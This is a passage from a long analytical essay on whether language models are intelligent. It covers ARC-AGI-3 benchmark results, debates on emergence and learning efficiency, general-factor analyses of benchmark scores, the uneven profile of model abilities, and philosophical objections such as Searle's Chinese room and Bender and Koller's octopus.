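The two columns differ in what a model can retain. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. Zeng's group had models write each game's rules as a program,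 check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's 99.9% was widely shared next to Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. The complaint is fair, but the article's title overstates it, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. A person who had to play from their own notes, with no memory of what they were thinking a moment ago, would probably do worse too. The standard set-up is better for comparing developers, and the adapter is better for finding out what a model can learn. Even in the standard set-up, the top score rose from under 1% to over 80% in nine months.

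Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so in these games a scaled system learned from experience at least as efficiently as people do. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, which is more than anyone would have to pay a person to play a puzzle game. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. The foundation is working on a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

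### More with less

The ARC tests measure efficiency from the outside, through a system's performance. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) focuses more on what makes a system efficient, and begins with the word "emergence". In writing about language models, the word usually means that an ability appeared suddenly or that nobody trained for it. The paper argues for keeping a stricter sense from the study of complex systems, in which something emerges when a system comes to have a new, shorter description that still predicts what it will do, whether or not the change is sudden. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and ignore the position and momentum of every molecule.

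To establish emergence in a neural network, researchers have to find compressed variables inside it that it uses to produce its outputs, rather than rely on high scores. Krakauer and colleagues think the Othello network's internal board is a possible case, but they note the evidence that it may be a bag of heuristics.

They also distinguish two sources of structure. In what they call "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, structure comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, it comes from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every weight in a language model to fit a vast record of what people have written. If that record contains enough worked arithmetic, training may simply have programmed the model to do arithmetic, and the result would not be emergent. This is a reason to demand better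 evidence, but it doesn't justify ruling language models out, because children's brains are knowledge-in systems too.

The argument about efficiency rests on a further distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable but not at all intelligent. It contains efficient methods for many kinds of sum, but it can't notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Adding more such methods is doing "more with more", whereas people at their best do "more with less". Physicists, for instance, have applied one short idea, the inverse square law, by analogy to gravity, electric charge, light and sound. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, economically and with little energy, using concepts that are easily adapted to other problems. They think language models have at best shown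 emergent capability, though they concede that evolution never selected the models for efficiency.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which monkeys and people learned pairs of arbitrary symbols, where the right pairing depended on a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a similar pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that let them infer the context. But people could also develop this pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown that instruction can change a language model in this way.

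That looks less secure now. A model's behaviour changes as soon as it reads an instruction, and researchers could test the open question of whether its internal representations reorganise in a comparable way. The evidence of economy is also better than it was in 2025. The swap from "France" to "China" inside Claude suggests that one representation has many uses. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. Such a model is a short description, made on the spot, that predicts what will happen next. It was presumably in Astra's reasoning and notes rather than its weights, but physicists also write down their compact descriptions, such as the inverse square law.

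Neither result shows a model carrying an idea from one field to a distant one, as happened with the inverse square law. Melanie Mitchell, one of the paper's three authors, also remains unconvinced. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) introduced her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" and that we lack adequate ways to measure it.

### Are human experts any different?

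Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that hardly any human thinking would pass this test. In a well-known 1980 experiment, people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When they read the story as part of a memory task and nobody told them it was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version of the experiment, the experimenters told people to use the story, and everyone found the solution.

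Experts are narrow as well, according to the studies that Kilov collects:

- Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict how well they did on a surgical simulator. Only experience with that simulator did.
- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.
- Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering a position if the pieces are placed at random.
- The better people were at bridge, the harder they found it to adapt when researchers changed the rules.

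Kilov concludes that experts mostly do "more with more". They have met so many situations that what looks new to an onlooker is familiar to them. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also accept as intelligent an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles. He thinks current language models already work somewhat like this.

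This is a good answer to anyone who compares a typical model with Isaac Newton. But most of the evidence is about whether a finished skill transfers, and is of little use for judging how much experience people needed to acquire it. A surgeon whose skill at one operation is no help in learning another may still learn the new one from a few dozen patients. The tumour experiment is also less damaging than it looks. People failed to notice the analogy, which is a real weakness, but they could use it perfectly well once they knew there was one.

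Krakauer and colleagues could also deny that a surgeon's skill at one operation is intelligence at all, since they say that people don't mistake impressive capabilities for intelligence in one another. That standard is demanding, and Kilov is right that most of us rarely meet it. But his own standard is too lenient. It could count a large collection of narrow programs as generally intelligent even if the collection had no way to tell which program to use on a new problem. Choosing between the programs, or noticing that none will work, takes more than adding another narrow program.

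Both papers also tend to treat language models as large collections of specialized skills, which is a better description of how the Llama models do arithmetic than of how Claude shares features between languages.

### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

Patel put a blunter version of the efficiency objection to Amodei, attributing it to Richard Sutton but saying he wasn't sure Sutton would phrase it that way. The argument is that something with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, plus specially built environments, to learn how to use Excel or a web browser. If developers have to supply all this, they lack the right learning algorithm and are scaling the wrong thing.

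Amodei accepts that people never see the trillions of words that language models are trained on. He calls the difference a puzzle, but guesses that it probably doesn't matter because we are comparing the wrong stages. A language model starts as random weights, while a baby's brain, which took evolution a very long time to produce, already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining between human evolution and an individual's learning. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and thinks models are very good at it, with room for a million tokens in their context.

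The analogy with evolution explains why starting from nothing should take so much data and compute, but it doesn't explain as well what the data are for. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and GPT-3's weights take up more than 400 times as much, so evolution can't have passed on anything like the contents of a trained network. It can supply a good learning procedure and some useful inclinations, but a child still has to learn every word and every fact, and does so from 100 million words. A model learns its words and facts in pretraining. That part of pretraining corresponds to childhood, and the model needs far more data for it than a child does.

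Calling pretraining a form of evolution would not help the model under Chollet's formula either, because the formula adds prior knowledge and experience together. A system that starts with most of the solution gets little credit for finding the rest.

In-context learning is a stronger reply, since results on ARC-AGI-3 support it. Frieder's system learns during a game without changing its weights. Its agents try a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then record what they have confirmed and ruled out in files they can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one chip. A model can still take in only a limited amount this way. A million tokens of context is about 750,000 words, which a child hears in five weeks. Anything beyond that has to go into notes, or into the weights through more training.

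Developers still build environments to teach models office software, which is odd if models learn so well in context. One reason is Amodei's hope that varied practice will generalise, and another may be cost. Training a skill into the weights makes it available to every user, whereas each copy of the model has to relearn a skill it picks up in context, at the customer's expense. But there would be much less demand for these environments if models could learn any job as readily as a new employee, so their existence is some evidence for Sutton's side.

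### Which efficiency should count?

| What is being judged | Evidence | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| The training process | Around 10 trillion tokens, against 100 million words | Much less efficient with language |
| The trained model on a new task | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | At least as efficient in these games |
| Energy | Tens of millions of kilowatt-hours to train, but little for a short answer | Far worse for training, sometimes comparable in use |

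Chen and his colleagues think that only the finished system matters. Their example is a chess master who took ten years to learn rather than one and plays just as well. They are right that the extra years don't matter when comparing how well the two masters play chess. But if both took up Go, most people would bet on the one who needed only a year, because speed of learning is evidence of how well someone will do at the next thing they learn. Chollet's definition is meant to capture this speed of learning, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

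We can test a language model on something new, though, instead of guessing from its training history. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that had learned slowly in training learned new games quickly. Someone who cares about speed of learning because it predicts how a system will handle unfamiliar tasks should give that result more weight than the 10 trillion tokens used in training. The games are small, closed worlds with clear feedback, so we would need similar results in messier work to extend the conclusion to most jobs.

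Other people care about the learning process itself. Commenting on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between an infant and a language model is too large for the chess comparison. The easiest explanation, she writes, is that a baby recognises a pattern while a model learns through the sheer amount of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, accepts the gap but asks whether it makes the two processes incommensurable. It needn't, because a model too small to store its training text must have found patterns in it, and may just need far more examples to find them. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, which is about whether developers have found a good way for systems to learn. But a poor way of learning can still produce an intelligent system, as evolution did.

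The comparison is different again for energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, which adds up to about 2,300 kilowatt-hours by the age of 13. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, on chips that manage 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, would take about 70 million kilowatt-hours, 30,000 times as much. The gap can disappear for a single answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute. An agent that works for hours uses far more. Krakauer and colleagues count all this against the models, since low energy use is part of what they mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter wouldn't count any of it. Even if energy use counts, it is unclear how to divide up the energy for training, because developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as they like, while every child has to start from the beginning.

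## Is there a single intelligence that grows with scale?

In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, Sam Altman wrote that the intelligence of an AI model is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence.

The rule assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Psychologists have disagreed about whether this is true even in humans ever since Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one factor, which he called *g* for general intelligence, underlies scores on very different tests.

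### How psychologists find a general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that each score perfectly predicts the other.

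In the simplest version of Spearman's idea, a person's score on test *i* is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ.

Here *g* is the person's level on the shared factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢ is everything specific to the test, including luck. If we scale *g* and all the scores to a variance of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and the factor accounts for λᵢ² of the variance in test *i*. If every test had a loading of 0.7, for example, every pair would correlate at 0.49 and *g* would account for 49% of the variance. Factor analysis starts from the correlations and finds the loadings that fit them best. In people, the largest factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

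Ilić and Gignac did the same with 591 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These are the correlations between four of their 12 tests:

| | Common sense | Word problems | Maths knowledge | US history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1 | | | |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | | |
| Maths knowledge | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |

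A single factor fits this table fairly well, with loadings of about 0.8 for common sense and word problems and 0.9 for maths knowledge and US history. But it predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 both between word problems and maths knowledge and between common sense and US history, while the actual correlations are 0.80 and 0.82. Each pair seems to share an extra skill, probably arithmetic for the first and following a passage of prose for the second. Psychologists handle this by adding narrower factors alongside the general one.

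The correlations between all 12 tests averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, much more than in people. Some of the difference is to be expected because many of the tests had hundreds of questions and models don't get tired, so the scores contain less noise. The tests also used only text, which should raise the correlations, though even verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

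Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this pattern of correlations, not a high level of ability. A group of people who all score badly can still have a *g* factor, so finding one in language models doesn't show that they have reached human level, which is what most people in AI mean by "artificial general intelligence".

### A factor need not be a cause

In a 1923 magazine article, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. He offered this as a narrow starting point until researchers knew more. Factor analysis alone adds only a little to this, because it shows that scores correlate but not why.

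Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Psychologists have proposed several causes, including mental energy, processing speed and a particular brain network. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the pattern could arise without any single cause. Suppose that people have 1,000 small, unrelated skills in varying combinations, and that each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, half of those each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. People's actual test scores correlate at roughly this level, but in this example no single capacity causes the correlation.

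Thomson's explanation fits language models well. If training gives a network many separate skills, as the quanta theory of scaling supposes, a larger network will have more of them and do better on almost any test. A general factor would then be something like a count of skills. It could still help predict scores, but it wouldn't be a general reasoning ability that the model applies to every task.

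### One factor or several?

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. With so few models, the fit was poor. But models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability.

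Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, come closest to testing Altman's rule. They took 77 base models and looked for principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores that capture as much as possible of the difference between models. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component followed

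S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where C is training compute and θ and ν are constants for that family. The straight line fitted well, with an R² above 0.9. The components were also useful for prediction. From the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers could accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

This supports Altman's rule within a family, although the constants differ between families, so the same compute yields more capability in some than in others. Ruan and colleagues also measured only training compute, while Altman includes the resources for running a model. A deeper problem is that the shape of the curve depends on the units. Nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a test is the same increase in ability as going from 80% to 90%. If we measured the same models by the length of the tasks they can complete, we could get a curve instead of a straight line. Test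 scores don't give us a unit of intelligence, and we can't call intelligence logarithmic without one.

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The method can compare two models that have taken different tests, as long as other models link those tests together. Estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use dates or compute.

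The choice of benchmarks seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch's index with one based on a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Psychologists have similarly found that people's *g* scores from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95.

### Size, dates and shared training

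Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Benchmark scores could correlate for a similar reason. Early language models were small and bad at nearly everything, while recent ones are large and good at most things, so any collection that includes both will show a strong general factor. Epoch AI warns that its correlations, which have a median of 0.73, are higher for benchmarks whose models span many years.

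In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tests. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that the factor is best understood as a proxy for model size. But controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tests only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people.

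Kearns's preferred analysis, which rescales the scores along an S-shaped curve and adjusts for model size, replaces the dominant factor with three large ones. The rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size, because nearly the same three factors appeared when he rescaled the scores without adjusting for size. The result is therefore not good evidence that size produced the dominant factor. His method predicted unseen tests somewhat better than Ruan and colleagues' method did, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

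Even if size explained the whole factor, the factor wouldn't be an illusion. Making a network larger improves its scores, whereas shoe size has no effect on vocabulary. We would still need to find out whether larger networks have more of one ability or of many.

Developers no longer publish the sizes of most leading models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. It covered 96 configurations of recent models, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the drop is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no drop. Adjusting for date also removes the real progress that came from developers finding better methods.

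Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024. The later group had only four models, so this is very weak evidence. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing collection, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance.

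He also subtracted the general component from scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and the correlations will average about −0.25 for almost any set of models. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

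Models also share training data, and thousands of those on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few base models. These modified models may do well or badly on the same tests because of what they inherited. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* therefore treats the base model as a common cause that researchers have to control for. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch, and work on improving their models' scores on all of them.

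Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only make it go up. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. The first component of Epoch's data accounts for about half the variance. Models score high on a much smaller second component if they are good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

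Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and the benefit didn't fully extend to mathematics, which is a little evidence for the contingent world. The money that developers spend on practice environments for particular industries is also evidence for it. But language models got better at many language tasks from predicting text alone, before anyone trained them on most of those tasks. Both views are probably partly right, with general improvement coming from pretraining and narrower gains from some of the later training.

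### Do the tests measure what their names suggest?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics test should correlate with other mathematics tests, and more strongly than it does with history tests. Without that difference, we can't tell whether a high score reflects mathematical ability or only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

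Language model benchmarks of the same kind often correlate only slightly more with each other than with benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a test of quantitative reasoning correlated at only 0.35 with a set of elementary mathematics questions, but at 0.68 with questions about health. Both mathematics tests were short, so noise may have weakened the correlation between them.

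Zhu suggests checking whether a benchmark measures something distinct by testing whether it forms a factor with similar benchmarks, and whether several factors predict its scores better than a single index does. He tried both tests on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. The four didn't form their own factor, and a single index explained 77% of the variance in their scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. A single index therefore captures most of what distinguishes these models, but it leaves out some real information.

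### One factor and an uneven profile

A group of models can show a strong general factor even if each model is better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on text, and 50, 40 and 30 on pictures. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet every model scores 40 points lower on pictures. Factor analysis can't detect this gap, because it begins by subtracting the average score on each test.

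*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real systems, whose profiles had much the same shape but differed in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest.

People in AI call this unevenness jaggedness. *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 paper by Google researchers, measured it with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

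Even rare, random errors can have this effect. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. But the errors in the exam weren't all random. About 73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. The smallest models made most of the mistakes in following simple written procedures. In about a third of those cases, the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer.

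The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it was designed to find weaknesses. The 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026) had to be easy for people but didn't have to be hard for models, and models still showed consistent weaknesses. Tests like these show that gaps exist, but not how often someone would encounter them in ordinary use.

OpenAI's records of its own work are useful here because they cover tasks its researchers needed done. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, without help, the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The Rundown AI notes that in an earlier OpenAI report,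 more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had required human intervention.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the most important gap is between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call it a "growing chasm". There is good reason to expect this gap, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the result. An older example is GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems but 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. These scores alone don't establish a chasm, because most people would find the research tasks harder too. To show that a model is uneven, we need to compare it with people on both kinds of task.

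That also means jaggedness is relative to human abilities. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models become fluent in Base64, a way of encoding data as text that almost nobody can read directly. Compared with a system that handled Base64 easily but struggled with pictures, a human's mix of abilities would look just as odd.

### Is there anything to be general about?

In the same interview, Amodei said that the progress of language models had changed his mind about intelligence. He was used to diagrams that put everything on one line, with Einstein only slightly above the village idiot. If those diagrams were right, AI would pass through the whole human range quickly and at about the same time for every task. But models could write a page without using the letter E and still made silly mistakes in simple proofs. He concluded that "intelligence isn't a spectrum", and that different skills reach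 the human range at different times.

His example is out of date, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But his general point still holds, because models went from weak to very strong at proof in about three years and still make mistakes on pictures that people find easy. Amodei also said that all these skills form in the same "blob", so he can believe that one process produces them without believing that they are one ability.

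The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. He argues that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being rational or moral. We judge whether someone has done something intelligently, and what counts depends on the context. A person who is poor at logic may be very good at understanding other people, and we call that intelligence too. Crane thinks psychologists who use the word for performance on IQ tests are only stipulating a narrow meaning. He denies that intelligence has a hidden nature for science to discover, or that there is a single scale running from a bacterium to a famous philosopher.

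Crane is right that the concept of intelligence covers too many things for any one test to settle what it means. But an evaluative concept can still allow comparisons. "Good at chess" is evaluative, and chess ratings rank players very well because everyone agrees on what winning is. The correlations between people's abilities are also an empirical finding, since they could have turned out to be zero. They give us some reason to rank people on a single scale for some purposes, but no reason to put people, machines and bacteria on the same scale.

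In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, said that it doesn't. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we don't notice the problems we can't imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no practical system can be equally good at every possible problem, but that human brains are still extremely general and could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

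LeCun answered with a calculation. Suppose that vision means giving a yes or no answer to a pattern of a million bits, about one for each fibre in the optic nerve. There are 2^(1,000,000) possible patterns. Each could get either answer, so there are

2^(2^1,000,000)

possible ways to respond to them all. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, at 32 bits each, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings. It can therefore implement only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible functions.

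The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every physical system, so we can't use it to judge whether a person is more general than a pocket calculator. Nearly all of those functions are also patternless lists of answers, which nobody could learn except by memorising them. Hassabis uses "general" to mean able to learn a wide range of things that do have structure, and people are much better at that than a calculator. LeCun said his disagreement was largely about vocabulary, as he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level". A system could be general in Hassabis's sense and still be much better at some tasks than others, so his view doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either.

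### When is one system more intelligent than another?

We can sometimes rank two systems without deciding what intelligence is. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the same on the other three. Anyone who accepts the list should agree that GPT-5 is ahead, however they weight the abilities and whatever units they use.

When two AI systems are compared, each is usually better at something. Suppose model X scores 90 for coding and 60 for vision, while model Y scores 80 and 85. With equal weights, Y wins by 82.5 to 75. X wins only if coding counts for more than about 71% of the total. A programmer and a radiologist could reasonably disagree about which model is better, and more testing wouldn't settle it. Even if they agreed on the weights, the ranking could depend on how each test converts answers into points.

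The stronger the general factor, the less the choice of weights is likely to matter. If abilities rise together, a model that is far ahead on one sensible average will be ahead on most others. We can therefore safely say that the best models of 2026 are more capable overall than GPT-3. Two leading models released in the same month differ less, so changing the weights can easily reverse their order. An index can also underrate specialized models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's own warning that narrow models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field.

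One alternative to an average score is to publish a profile of a model's abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a method called ADeLe, which rates how much each task demands of a set of broad abilities and rates models on the same abilities. Researchers can then predict how a model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on. An average score is much worse for this when tasks demand different abilities.

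Comparing models with people is harder still. The general factor in language models comes from differences between models, and the one in people from differences between people. Neither can be used to weigh proving a theorem in topology against reading a picture correctly. If someone specifies the tasks and their weights, we can say whether a model does better than a person. Otherwise, the question of whether a model is more intelligent than a human may have no definite answer, even if the model is far better than every human at mathematics.

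## Must an intelligent system have meanings, goals and a point of view of its own?

Some critics would not call a language model intelligent at all, however high its scores, because they think it lacks something that every intelligent being has. They say its knowledge belongs to other people, its words mean nothing to it, it has no goals or body, or there is no single entity that could be intelligent. Even where they are right, what is missing may matter more for understanding, consciousness or responsibility than for intelligence.

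### Borrowed knowledge

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The model only connects the person to them. On this view, a language model belongs with writing, print and library catalogues, and it is a mistake to think of it as an intelligent agent at all. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and considers language models a new form of information retrieval more than a kind of mind.

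They also compare models to markets. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most have never heard of the mine. The price sums up what many people know, but nobody would say that the price knows anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) adds that someone with access to a model and its training text can trace an answer to particular sources and their authors.

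Somebody has to come up with the things that a culture passes on. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals can do this because they perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do the same, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it and that scaling wouldn't help.

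The obvious reply is that people borrow nearly everything too. An engineer who uses calculus didn't invent it, and probably never would have alone. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that learning from others may be the secret of our success as a species, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the economist Brad DeLong's description of humanity as an "anthology intelligence". We still call individual engineers intelligent because of what they can do with the calculus they learned.

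So the argument depends on whether models add anything to the text they were trained on. The mathematical results of late 2026 are hard to credit to the people who wrote that text, since none of them had found those proofs. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, models also acted in unfamiliar surroundings, worked out how those surroundings behaved and corrected their own mistakes. That covers most of what Farrell's group said agents do, though only in small, closed worlds, and somebody else had set the goal of winning. Models can still be cultural technologies, since a model can connect a job applicant to millions of letter writers and also solve a problem that none of those writers could.

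*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) goes further and calls language models social actors, because their answers shape what people decide, and those decisions shape the world in which later models learn. The label is useful for studying the models' effects, but its definition covers anything whose behaviour influences others in a social system, which may include a market.

Bender (2026) has a different reason for not crediting AI systems with intelligence. She argues that the name "AI" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems for folding proteins, playing chess, translating and chatting, which creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. Her complaint about the name is fair, but it doesn't apply to a single language model that translates, writes programs and proves theorems with the same weights.

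The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that ability need not come from someone who already understands. He called this "competence without comprehension". Termites build tall, well-ventilated mounds, although no termite has a plan of the mound and nothing in evolution understood ventilation. Evolution kept whatever worked, and training does the same, so a model's abilities needn't have existed beforehand in the mind of a developer or an author.

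The comparison has two limits. Evolution had no texts to learn from, while a language model starts with text by people who understood their subjects. And Dennett's phrase is as much a warning as a defence, because a model, like a termite, may do something very well without understanding it. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, so he would next ask how much a model can do with what it has learned.

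Borrowing matters a great deal for deciding whom to credit or pay. Farrell and colleagues point out that the people who produce information and those who distribute it have opposed interests, and that a few companies own the largest models. But a student who learned everything from textbooks may still be intelligent, and we can test this by setting a problem that isn't in them.

### What do the words mean to the model?

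In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he answers them by following the rules to match shapes with other shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, and concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding.

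The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Others replied that the program could be put in a robot with cameras, but Searle said the camera signals would just be more symbols.

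To imitate GPT-3 by hand, the man with the rulebook in Searle's story would have to do about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each token, or roughly two per weight. At one operation a second, a single token would take him about 11,000 years. Searle could still be right, since a slow process could lack understanding as easily as a fast one. But the scale suggests that our reaction to his story is a poor guide to a process that nobody could watch or follow.

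Searle granted that the room gives the right answers, so his argument is about understanding. Someone who defines intelligence by success at goals can accept the whole argument and still call the room intelligent.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say. It has never observed the objects that the words stand for, so it couldn't pick out a word's referent from "a set of (physical)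 alternatives" (quoted in Cappelen and Dever).

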